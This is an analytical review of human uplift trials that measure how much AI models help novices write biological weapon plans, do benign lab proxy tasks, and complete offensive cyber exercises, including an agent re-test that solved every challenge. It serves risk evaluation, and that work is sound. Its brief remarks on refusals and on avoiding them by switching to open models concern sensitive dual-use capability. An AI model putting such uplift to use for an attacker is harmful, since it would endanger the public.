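Models raised the average score on all eight sets except Long-Form Virology. Both groups in that set received the published paper the task was based on, so neither had to find it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this left the models much less to contribute. The result illustrates how uplift depends on what the control group already has. It is also less reliable than the results from the other sets, because the instructions for the last part accidentally omitted a required section.

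Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert results. They scored 27.7% on VCT against the experts' 22.2%, and 41.3% on HPCT against 31.0%. Experts did better on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT), with 32.5% against 25.3%. The comparison favours the novices because they had up to 90 minutes for each task on these three tests, while experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The control group had the same time limit as the novices with models but scored only 5.1% on VCT, so extra time alone does not explain the novices' scores.

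This is strong evidence that models help novices answer difficult written biology questions, but most of the tests depended on the same ten people. Some participants in the study also had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts, so biology novices without that experience might gain less.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. They used language models to classify what participants had written, and these classifiers applied a separate label, "LLM refusal", to 25% of participants with models and 22% of those without. Since the control group had no models, either the label meant something other than a model's refusal or the classification was unreliable. The 89.6% figure is therefore weaker evidence about safeguards than the test scores are about uplift.

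### When the model does better alone

Models working alone often outscored novices who used models. On MBCT, models alone scored 49.2% and assisted novices scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. The novices could have improved their scores by copying a strong model's answers.

Many participants did not trust the models enough to defer to them. Most tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models. Those who deferred more tended to do better. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a user who changes one part of a correct answer and makes it wrong gets no marks for that question.

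The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a test of specialist knowledge from many fields. Novices with models scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to working back and forth with a model. Leaked questions could also explain it, because a few participants found the questions posted in full online, which led Zhang and colleagues to stop collecting data on this test early.

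A human trial therefore measures what particular users got from a model, which may be less than a user could get. Uplift can rise without any change to the models if people get better at using them. A trial that finds little uplift is poor evidence that a model is safe if the same model does much better alone. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* included no comparable test of the models alone, so its null result could mean either that the models lacked the knowledge or that participants failed to extract it.

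A model's score by itself can also be misleading, because an attacker would have no ready-made question to give it. Copying the model's answers works better on an exam than in a long project, where each answer has to fit with the next. Evaluators need both the model's score and the scores of people using it, and the gap between them partly measures how much the result depends on the user.

The gap was large on Screening Evasion, where the assisted novices scored zero and the models that Liu and colleagues tested as agents averaged between 39% and 78%. The two studies used different models and may have scored the task differently, so the figures are not directly comparable. But if an agent can do the work itself, a trial in which people chat with a model will substantially underestimate how useful the model is. Such underestimates become more likely as agents improve.

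### Anthropic's trials

Few developers have published human trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists a trial only for Anthropic. In that trial, which Anthropic reported when it released Claude Opus 4, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a list of key steps.

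| Group | Average score | Score relative to control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic's threat analysis treated a ratio of 2.8 or less as acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more, the threshold that Ho and Berg criticised, as a significant additional risk. A ratio of 2.8 was equivalent to an achievable score of 70%, and Opus 4 came close to it. Although Opus 4's measured ratio was below 2.8, Anthropic decided that it could not rule out the dangerous capability.

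The small sample supports that caution, because a trial of this size could not reliably distinguish a ratio of 2.5 from one of 2.8. Anthropic does not define the ± figures in its description of the trial. If they are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for Opus 4's ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.7, and it is wider if they are standard errors.

The ratio also compares scores for written plans, not chances of success. Every participant made at least one critical error, meaning a mistake serious enough to make the plan fail. If success means a plan with no critical errors, nobody in any group succeeded, so the risk ratio is undefined. The trial shows that Opus 4 helped people get more parts of the plan right, but not that it made them more likely to produce a plan that would work.

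For later models, Anthropic also tested people with doctorates in biology on virology tasks. Participants with Claude Opus 4.5 reportedly scored 1.97 times as high as the control group. Those with Mythos Preview reportedly averaged 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for those with the internet alone, a ratio of about 1.7. A stronger control group leaves less room for improvement, so the lower ratio does not mean that Mythos Preview was less helpful. With a control score of 0.37, the ratio cannot exceed 2.7, so no model could reach a limit of 2.8.

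Counting critical errors avoids this ceiling. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, participants in the virology trial made an average of 4.3 critical errors with that model, compared with 5.6 with Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. Participants did worse with the newer Opus model, which suggests that differences of about one error may reflect the participants or chance as much as the model. No participant produced a complete laboratory method with Mythos Preview.

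A fall in the average number of critical errors could still matter even if no participant succeeds. Suppose critical errors occur independently, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of random events. If the average fell from 6.6 errors to 4.3, the share of attempts with no errors would rise tenfold, from about 0.14% to about 1.4%. A trial with a few dozen people would probably produce no complete success at either average. Real participants differ in ability, so the most capable might produce an error-free method sooner than this calculation suggests.

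Anthropic ran another trial in which participants planned a catastrophic biological scenario. Graders judged that no plan made with Mythos Preview was both highly uplifted by the model and likely to succeed. The model could still have provided large uplift on plans that would fail. The result offers some reassurance about the plans as written, but it doesn't show how close the best participants came to meeting both criteria.

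### What a written plan cannot show

Planning trials test the ability to choose a route, which fixed benchmark questions about a single step do not. One of RAND's teams with a model avoided some of the hardest biology in its scenario, and its plan scored 5.11, the highest of the 12 main teams.

But graders can judge only what participants write down. OpenAI noted that people using the internet may find an important detail and leave it out, whereas a model tends to produce long, detailed answers. Some of the rise in completeness may therefore have come from participants writing down more details. Zhang and colleagues also found that answers from people with models were about 38 words longer on average. Hiding which group an answer came from does not remove the advantage of a longer answer.

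A written plan is also a single attempt. In a real project, a user might find and correct an error that would ruin the plan on paper, and so lose only time, but other users might never find it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, neither the participants with models nor the control group could reliably tell when an answer was wrong. When they said they were 100% confident, participants with models were right only about 45% of the time, and the control group roughly 35%.

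Anthropic calls text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real attacks because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. It says that its best estimates of real-world uplift depend on a probabilistic model, and that experts disagree about how large an obstacle hands-on skill is. Scores for written plans cannot settle that disagreement, because participants never have to carry the plans out.

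OpenAI found that detailed instructions and troubleshooting advice for dangerous biological work were already easy to find online, yet biological terrorism has been rare. It inferred that a lack of laboratory access and specialist expertise was more likely to hold attackers back than a lack of information. If so, an attacker with a perfect written plan would still have the hardest steps left to do.

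## Trials in real laboratories

A person who gets good written answers from an AI model may still fail when handling real cells and DNA. Active Site, a research non-profit, tested this in the summer of 2025 in the largest trial of its kind so far. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 153 novices who worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks. Half could use AI models and the internet, and half could use only the internet.

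### How the Active Site trial worked

The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five participants were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so most knew some science but were new to laboratory work.

Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the control group. The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. They could later use GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out during the trial. The models ran without safety classifiers. Software blocked all AI tools for the control group. Both groups could read online forums but could not post questions or ask anyone for help.

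Participants came to 39 sessions of four hours each. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to find a method, work out which equipment it needed and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. There were five:

- *Pipetting*: measure out very small volumes of liquid accurately, as a warm-up.
- *Cell culture*: keep human cells alive and growing over several generations.
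- *Molecular cloning*: assemble pieces of DNA into two specified molecules.
- *Virus production*: make a harmless virus in human cells.
- *RNA measurement*: find out how much of a certain genetic molecule a sample contains.

Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome as completion of all three tasks in the core sequence, which were cell culture, cloning and virus production. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from. These precautions are useful because members of one funder, the Frontier Model Forum, sell the models being tested. Hong and colleagues say that funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

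### What the tasks stood for and what they left out

The core sequence of tasks is a benign proxy for making a virus from its genetic sequence. For safety, Hong and colleagues separated the steps. They supplied the DNA for virus production themselves instead of using the molecules that participants assembled in the cloning task, so nobody carried out the whole process.

The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and the cloning was simpler than it would be in practice. Active Site says the harmless virus is generally thought easier to make than some dangerous ones. Real attempts would therefore probably succeed less often than those in the trial.

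The effect of these omissions on the measured uplift is less clear. If AI makes no difference to the missing steps, the ratio between the two groups still applies to the longer chain. If a model would help someone find suppliers or plan how the steps fit together, the trial understates its value. The ban on outside help may have led the trial to overstate the model's value, because a real attacker could write to a scientist under a pretext and would have less to gain from a model after getting advice that way.

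### Results

Five of the 76 people in the control group completed the core sequence (6.6%), as did four of the 77 in the AI group (5.2%).

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
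| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, though cell culture came closest (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of the control group, a significant difference (p = 0.025). But Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, and excluding people who dropped out can unbalance groups that were alike at the start. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. This faster and somewhat more frequent success is the best-supported benefit in the trial.

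After seeing how few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues decided to also combine all five tasks in one statistical model, which allowed for differences in task difficulty and participant skill. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. Because the estimate of how much AI's effect varies between tasks is based on only five tasks, the upper limit of 2.62 depends partly on the model's assumptions. That limit applies to a single task, and happens to be the same as the upper limit for the whole core sequence in the table.

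### What the null result excludes

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. When planning their trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. A trial with 75 people in each group has 90% power to detect a difference that large.

Their expectations came from pilot simulations, which predicted that 53% of the control group would succeed at cell culture, 58.5% at cloning and 42% at virus production. The prediction for cell culture was nearly right, but only 18% succeeded at cloning and 12% at virus production.

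With so few successes, the trial could miss a large effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success from a base of 6.6%, the completion rate would have risen to about 12%, or from five people to nine or ten. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%. With five successes in the control group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result. A trial with a 90% chance of detecting doubled odds would need about 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as in this one.

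The trial can still exclude large gains. The 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. That excludes the 21.6-point gain that Hong and colleagues had planned for, and the 15-point gain that METR's post gives as an example of a larger effect a future trial might find. Mid-2025 models did not enable even one more novice in seven to do this work.

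The interval for the risk ratio is less reassuring. It runs from AI cutting the chance of completion by three quarters to AI making completion 2.6 times as likely, so the trial cannot exclude a doubling. A doubling would matter even if it meant only a few more completions per hundred people, because in the product model the chance of a successful attack rises in proportion to the ratio.

Five of the 76 novices in the control group completed all three core tasks using only the internet, given a laboratory, the materials and eight weeks. The need for hands-on skill stopped most of the group. METR's post says experts had disagreed strongly about how well unaided novices would do, so this result gives future trials a baseline to plan from.

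### Why more progress did not lead to more success

Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each. The AI group did better at 21 of them, all but the last step of cloning. Active Site's own summary of the trial gives 16 of 17, apparently because it divides the tasks differently.

Chance could explain much of the contrast with the main result. Active Site points out that when only about 6% of people finish, one or two lucky participants can change the outcome. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the risk ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. Active Site also notes that effects are easier to detect when about half of the participants succeed. About half succeeded at cell culture and many of the early steps, but success rates for the other tasks in the table were far lower or, for pipetting, much higher.

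The count of 21 steps out of 22 is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps are not independent. Anyone who completes the fifth step of a task also counts as having completed the first four. If more people in one group start a task and both groups then drop out at the same rate, that group will lead at every step. A fairer measure counts each person once, by the furthest step they reached. On that measure, Hong and colleagues estimate an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task. This is moderately good evidence that people with AI got further.

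AI also seems to have helped people start on cloning but not finish it. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the control group but was no better at choosing the right ones, because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended unsuitable materials.

Cloning probably determined the main result. Fourteen people in the AI group made the virus, compared with nine in the control group. But only four of the 14 completed the whole core sequence, compared with five of the nine. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so most of the other ten in the AI group had presumably failed at cloning, which would have stopped them before the virus stage in a real attempt.

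These figures also allow a rough check of the product model. Multiplying the risk ratios for the three core tasks gives 1.6, but the ratio for completing all three was 0.79. The trial is too small for this to refute the model, since 1.6 lies well within the interval. The evidence that steps share skills is clearer. In the control group, 14 of the 76 people succeeded at cloning, compared with at least five of the nine who made the virus. Multiplying average success rates would therefore badly underestimate how many people complete the sequence.

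Measures of partial progress also depend on the thresholds researchers choose. In virus production, 13% of each group reached the official halfway milestone, so AI appeared to make no difference by that measure. But 18% of the AI group met the standard for full success, so at least four people met that standard without reaching the halfway milestone. Hong and colleagues had lowered the standard for success after the trial, though before they knew who was in which group, because they had given participants too little DNA to reach the original one.

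### Why benchmarks had suggested more

The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study used several of the same models as those in the Active Site trial, and their odds of answering a written biology question correctly were 4.16 times the control group's. In the Active Site trial, the odds ratio was only about 1.8 for cell culture and below 1 for the core sequence. Benchmarks had made larger gains seem likely, and many of the experts who forecast the trial's result expected larger gains.

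Part of the explanation may be that laboratory work depends on tacit skill, which people learn by watching and practising. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach sterile handling, or how healthy cells look, better than text can. But tacit skill does not explain why AI helped most clearly with cell culture, which experts thought depended heavily on it. Nor does it explain why AI did not help with cloning, where much of the difficulty lies in choosing the right DNA and materials, which people can do at a computer.

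The failure at cloning may therefore be partly due to weaknesses in the models or in how people used them. Participants consulted the models by chat, whereas on ABC-Bench, models that could run biology software designed DNA fragments far better than the experts did. If that ability carries over to the laboratory, newer models working as agents could remove an obstacle that chatbots did not remove in 2025.

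Another explanation is that novices ask vaguer questions than the technically worded ones experts write for benchmarks, and may not notice a wrong answer. The surveys fit this explanation. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study did gain a great deal, but they started from a well-defined question, which people working in a laboratory have to formulate themselves.

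Weak elicitation is the explanation that matters most for safety, because it would mean the trial understated what the models could do. Some participants hardly used the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment is an obvious thing to show a model. The 40% figure may be too high, because Hong and colleagues could count images sent to OpenAI's and Google's models but not to Claude.

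People who used the models more were not significantly more successful at cell culture, which counts against this explanation. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that more use does not simply bring more benefit. The evidence is weak because the estimate is imprecise, and is consistent with heavier use more than doubling the odds of success. Participants also chose how much to use the models, so people who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a real benefit.

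The users' own ability made a clearer difference. A participant who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning had 1.9 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture, about the same advantage as having AI. A future trial could test how much of the shortfall comes from poor use of the models by adding a group that receives weeks of training with them instead of four hours. METR's post also raises the possibility that other people will spend months building tools that make a model more useful than it was at release, and a trial run soon after release cannot measure that improvement.

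### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The participants were ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Over three days they tried to put a piece of DNA into harmless laboratory bacteria so that the bacteria would make a certain protein. An instrument then checked for the protein.

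On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about 26% of the time. The second attempt is harder to interpret because experts helped participants who were stuck, which made the groups more alike. The control group's published totals are also inconsistent, since Romero-Severson and colleagues report one success on the first attempt and one more on the second, but give the total as three.

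The paper presents the study as a pilot, and its observations are more useful than its success rates. In an early version, participants used a model that could see and speak, and it kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The o1 model did not have this problem, but users complained that reading its long answers slowed the work down. A written benchmark would probably not detect either problem.

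Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing a task that few or no people in the control group can complete, because an easier one leaves little room to see an improvement. Although the Active Site trial lacked power because so few people succeeded, a very hard task works well if AI makes it possible. If nobody in a control group of 76 had succeeded, five successes in the AI group would have been enough for a significant result. Detecting a moderate improvement requires an easier task, one that perhaps a quarter to a half of people can do unaided.

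They also recommend dividing a task into parts that participants can attempt even after failing an earlier one. This would show where AI helps and give researchers enough data on the later parts. They argue that uplift studies should replace formal significance tests with detailed description, because people and circumstances vary too much. Description can show how a model helps or misleads someone, but not whether three successes in one group and one in the other are due to the model or to the particular people in each group.

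### The UK institute's findings

The findings in UK AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* sound more alarming. In one study, non-experts tried to write laboratory instructions for recreating a virus. The odds of writing a feasible set were 4.7 times as high for those with AI as for those with only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9).

This result is about writing. It is close in size to the one Zhang and colleagues found, and it does not conflict with the Active Site trial. UK AISI scores laboratory instructions written by models on a ten-point scale, where anything below five lacks an essential part. To check the scale, it had selected instructions tried in a real laboratory. The check shows that instructions with a good score can work, but not that a novice could carry them out.

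News coverage blurred these distinctions. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that AI made non-experts almost five times more likely to write feasible instructions, and that UK AISI had tested this in a laboratory. The "almost five times" figure is an odds ratio of 4.7, so the chance of writing feasible instructions rose by a smaller factor.

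UK AISI also reports that in its internal studies novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It gives no numbers and does not describe the study design or any control group. Without a comparison group, these successes don't show how much the model helped. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 69% of novices with AI succeeded at cell culture, but so did 55% of those without it.

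The link between heavier use and success seems to contradict Hong and colleagues, but it may arise because people who give up early have less time to ask questions and also fail. Use and success would then rise together even if the model were no help. Hong and colleagues partly avoided this problem by measuring average use per session.

UK AISI also wrote troubleshooting questions as a novice might ask them, with photographs like those a beginner might take. In mid-2025, models outscored experts on these questions for the first time, so technical wording is not the only reason models do well on benchmarks. UK AISI also found that models could look up DNA sequences but struggled to assemble them into a complete design, which matches the trouble the Active Site participants had with cloning.

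### Novices or experts

Many biosecurity researchers object that trials with novices study the wrong people. A trained biologist knows what to ask, notices a bad answer and can act on a good one, so experts should benefit from a better model before novices do. If so, a developer that waits for a trial to show novice uplift will learn about the danger late. Some past attackers also had training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees.

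The reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would want to cause mass death. That would be 300 people in a population of 300 million, but an average of only 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology doctorates. Experts would then be the greater threat only if each were more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice.

The Active Site trial gives a rough idea of the size of that advantage. About 1 in 15 novices completed the core sequence without AI, so even an expert certain to complete it would be only about 15 times as likely to succeed. On these tasks alone, the larger number of novices would matter more. But the trial gave novices a laboratory and materials, which an expert may already have and a novice would have to obtain. If experts also had a 15-fold advantage at each of two further independent bottlenecks, their total advantage would be more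 than 3,000-fold. The answer therefore depends on the steps that the trial left out, and on whether experts are as likely as everyone else to want to attack.

No published trial appears to have compared trained biologists with and without AI at the bench. METR's post explains why such a trial would be harder to run than one with novices. Experts are hard to recruit, success at original research is hard to define, and the work would need closer oversight because it could itself be hazardous. Experts also differ greatly in skill, so randomly chosen groups may not be equally skilled unless they are large.

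A crossover design would reduce that last problem. Each expert would do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and half of them would start with AI. Researchers would then compare each expert's performance with and without AI. If people's times on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.6, a crossover trial needs about a fifth as many participants as a trial with separate groups. However, what people learn from AI in the first task may help them in the second.

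### OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5

The closest public evidence about skilled users comes from OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025). OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, which Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) describes as a biosecurity startup. GPT-5 suggested changes to a cloning method, and laboratory tests showed whether they worked. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 shows a breakthrough in wet lab biology*, this process was repeated over multiple rounds in a tightly controlled system. OpenAI reports that the method became 79 times as efficient.

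The 79-fold gain in efficiency compares an improved method with the original, so it is not comparable with the trials' risk ratios, which compare people who have AI with people who don't. No group of scientists tried to improve the same method without GPT-5. Greater efficiency is also of little use to someone who cannot get the method to work at all.

The Active Site trial also involved cloning, but novices with AI did no better at it than novices without. In the GPT-5 experiment, the model improved the cloning method considerably when its suggestions went through repeated laboratory tests. Active Site participants had GPT-5 too, but only for about the last two weeks of the trial. The contrast fits the view that skilled users gain more from AI, but is only weak evidence for that view, because the GPT-5 result comes from a single experiment by the model's developer and the two studies measured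 success differently.

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) compares the Active Site trial with Zhang and colleagues' study and notes that neither covers a novice who designs an experiment with AI and has trained staff or an automated commercial laboratory carry it out. This would remove most of the barriers that stopped the Active Site participants. The main remaining barrier would be the laboratory's checks on its customers and their orders, and no trial has tested how well a novice with AI could get past them.

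### The missing repeat

Nobody appeared to have published a repeat of the Active Site trial with 2026 models by early October 2026, more than a year after its last session. The trial remains the best evidence about novices in a laboratory, but its participants used models that are now several generations old. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

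METR's post suggests that if its proposed twice-yearly trials were too infrequent, a trial could run continuously and recruit new participants as new models came out. The post adds that a developer can release a model before running the trial only if it can still tighten the safeguards after a bad result. That may be acceptable for a model used through the developer's own service, provided the risk in the meantime is low. It does not work for an open model, because the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded.

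## Trials in which people attempt cyber exercises with and without AI

Unlike biology trials, cyber trials can let participants carry out a whole attack without harming anyone, by using a practice system as the target. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports the results of such a trial, which RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The participants were below the level of expert attackers, the group at issue when a developer argues that its model cannot turn a non-expert into a competent intruder.

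### RAND's trial

The 157 participants included novices and more technical people, some with cybersecurity backgrounds. RAND randomly assigned half of them to use AI and the rest to control groups without it. The AI group used chatbots running leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours to work on three attack chains, each a series of linked questions that led to a complete attack. The exercises covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws.

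Uplift on the complete chains was mostly not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. On the harder chains, nearly everyone failed with or without AI.

Aguirre and colleagues see the larger gain among novices as possible skill-levelling, in which AI helps weaker performers most and so narrows the gap in performance. They call the evidence limited, and a rough calculation supports this. If half the participants were novices, each tier had about 39 people with AI and 39 without. With success rates near 50%, the 95% interval for the novices' gain would run from about 4 points worse with AI to 40 points better. Even if AI helped both tiers equally, chance would produce a difference of 13 points or more between their gains about four times in ten. A trial would need nearly 120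 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 58%.

The risk ratio for the novices' 18-point gain depends on their success rate without AI. A rise from 10% to 28% would nearly triple their chance of success, whereas a rise from 70% to 88% would increase it by only about a quarter. Technical participants probably had a higher success rate without AI, which would have left them less room to improve.

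The failures on the harder chains give a better indication of the size of the gain. If none of the roughly 78 people with AI had completed a chain, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true completion rate would be about 4.6%. The 2025 chatbots therefore did not enable large numbers of non-experts to complete these attacks in a working day. The risk ratio remains unknown because the control group's completion rate was also close to zero.

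Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. Neither difference was statistically significant. Comparing only those who finish can also hide a benefit. Suppose eight people would need 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 16 hours without AI, and the time limit is 8 hours. Four finish, taking 5 hours on average. If AI halves everyone's time, all eight finish, taking 4.5 hours on average. Among finishers, AI appears to increase speed by only 11%, although it doubled each person's speed.

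Half of the AI group had a model refuse a request at least once, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues say this made participants less efficient. The trial therefore measured what people got from models that sometimes refused, whereas the Active Site trial in biology used models with the safety classifiers removed. An attacker could avoid some refusals by using an open model, though it would be somewhat less capable.

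### Onboarding and execution

AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this onboarding uplift, meaning that AI gave people some combination of basic skills and the motivation to continue. They distinguish it from execution uplift, which would be a better chance of success at tasks throughout the chain. In the Active Site laboratory trial, AI similarly seemed to help novices start on cloning but not finish it.

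The two kinds of uplift affect the whole attack differently. Suppose 100 novices attempt a chain of four questions. Without AI, 40 of them answer the first, and half of those who reach each later question answer it. The first kind of uplift raises the number who answer the first question from 40 to 60 and changes nothing else. The second raises the success rate on each later question from 50% to 60%, while the number who answer the first stays at 40.

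| Novices who have answered | Without AI | Onboarding uplift only | Execution uplift only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Second question | 20 | 30 | 24 |
| Third question | 10 | 15 | 14.4 |
| Fourth question | 5 | 7.5 | 8.6 |

A gain of ten points at each of three later questions raises success on the whole attack more than a gain of 20 points at the first, because the ratios between the two groups' success rates multiply across questions. If AI helps only with onboarding, the AI group's lead shrinks from 20 people to 2.5, even though AI makes nobody worse at the later questions and the ratio between the groups stays at 1.5. A shrinking lead is therefore not evidence that the model has begun to hinder people.

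Comparing success rates only among people who reach a question has a different weakness. People who needed AI to get past the first question may be less skilled than those who could pass it alone. If so, they would lower the AI group's success rate on the next question and could hide a real benefit there. Evaluators could avoid this by letting some participants start partway through the chain, much as the Los Alamos researchers recommended for laboratory tasks.

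The step where AI helps most is not necessarily the bottleneck. But if the target is so weak that the later steps are easy, the bottleneck for novices may be not knowing how to begin. Google DeepMind's estimates of attack costs would not reveal this because they assumed the attacker was a specialist.

Aguirre and colleagues recommend that evaluators concentrate on bottleneck tasks where a small uplift could quickly increase the number of successful attacks. They also advise developers to avoid enabling new would-be attackers, and security teams to expect attackers to be more persistent. That advice depends partly on whether the motivational effect carries over to crime. A volunteer may give up on a frustrating exercise because nothing depends on it, whereas an attacker has a reason to continue. But early success might also persuade someone to attempt an attack they would otherwise never have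 tried. The trial could not measure this effect because everyone in it had already agreed to take part.

### The same challenges with an agent

RAND published a re-test four weeks after the trial. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model write and run commands on a computer. Using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total usage fees.

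The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful cyber knowledge, and intervened only when a process stopped responding. They concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges, including some that had defeated technically advanced people using chatbots. They also thought it reasonable to assume that novices can exploit many systems with known, unpatched flaws "very soon, if not now".

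The result is strong evidence that public models can now complete the exercises. It supports the conclusion about novices less directly, because the people running the tool were RAND researchers, who knew that the challenges had solutions and could recognise when a process had stalled. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some non-technical users may find installing and running Claude Code daunting, but argue that this barrier is falling quickly, partly because chatbots can help. That is plausible, and a short trial with novices could test it.

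One model also used progress that another model had already made on a target, which saved time and money but made its task easier than the one the human participants had faced. Evaluators can prevent this by restoring the target to its original state before each run. Sperisen and colleagues also warn that, in practice, an agent might exploit what an earlier intruder left behind in a partly repaired system.

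### What changed between the studies

Several conditions changed at once.

| | Trial | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Leading models of August 2025 and earlier | Sonnet and Opus 4.6 |
| How the model worked | Chatbot that gave advice | Agent that ran commands itself |
| Who carried out the attack | Novices and technical participants | The agent, with minimal supervision by researchers |
| Time | Eight hours | Under an hour for each challenge |
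| Harder chains | Nearly everyone failed | The agent solved all of them |

Newer models are probably part of the explanation. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that each generation outperformed the one before. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens also improved performance by up to 59%, and this required no particular technical skill from the operator. An autonomous agent can easily use a large token budget, whereas someone who has to read each answer and type the next request uses far fewer tokens in eight hours.

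The change from chatbot to agent probably mattered too. A novice with a chatbot has to describe the situation, carry out the advice and report any errors, and can go wrong at any of these steps. An agent reads the error message directly and tries again. Agents were already doing well on some exercises before RAND's trial began. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* reports that five of eight teams of AI agents solved 19 of 20 challenges in a contest in spring 2025, and the best finished just outside the top 20 among 403 human teams. Anthropic reports that Claude kept pace with the fastest human team for about the first 17 minutes of that contest.

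The security company Wiz worked with Irregular on a test that is closer to RAND's conditions because it used two of the same models. In *AI Agents vs Humans*, agents running GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted ten laboratory challenges based on real flaws, and were generally highly proficient when they had a specific target. This suggests that some of the models in RAND's trial could have achieved more as agents than as advisers, although Wiz's challenges were different and may have been easier.

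Human direction still helped in less structured work. SC Media, a security news outlet, describes what appears to be a case study from the same research, in which an agent and a human analyst investigated a suspicious event. The agent worked for an hour and used its tools about 500 times without finding the weakness. The analyst found it and gained full access in about five minutes. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it is an example of the less structured work that exercises with a clear target leave out.

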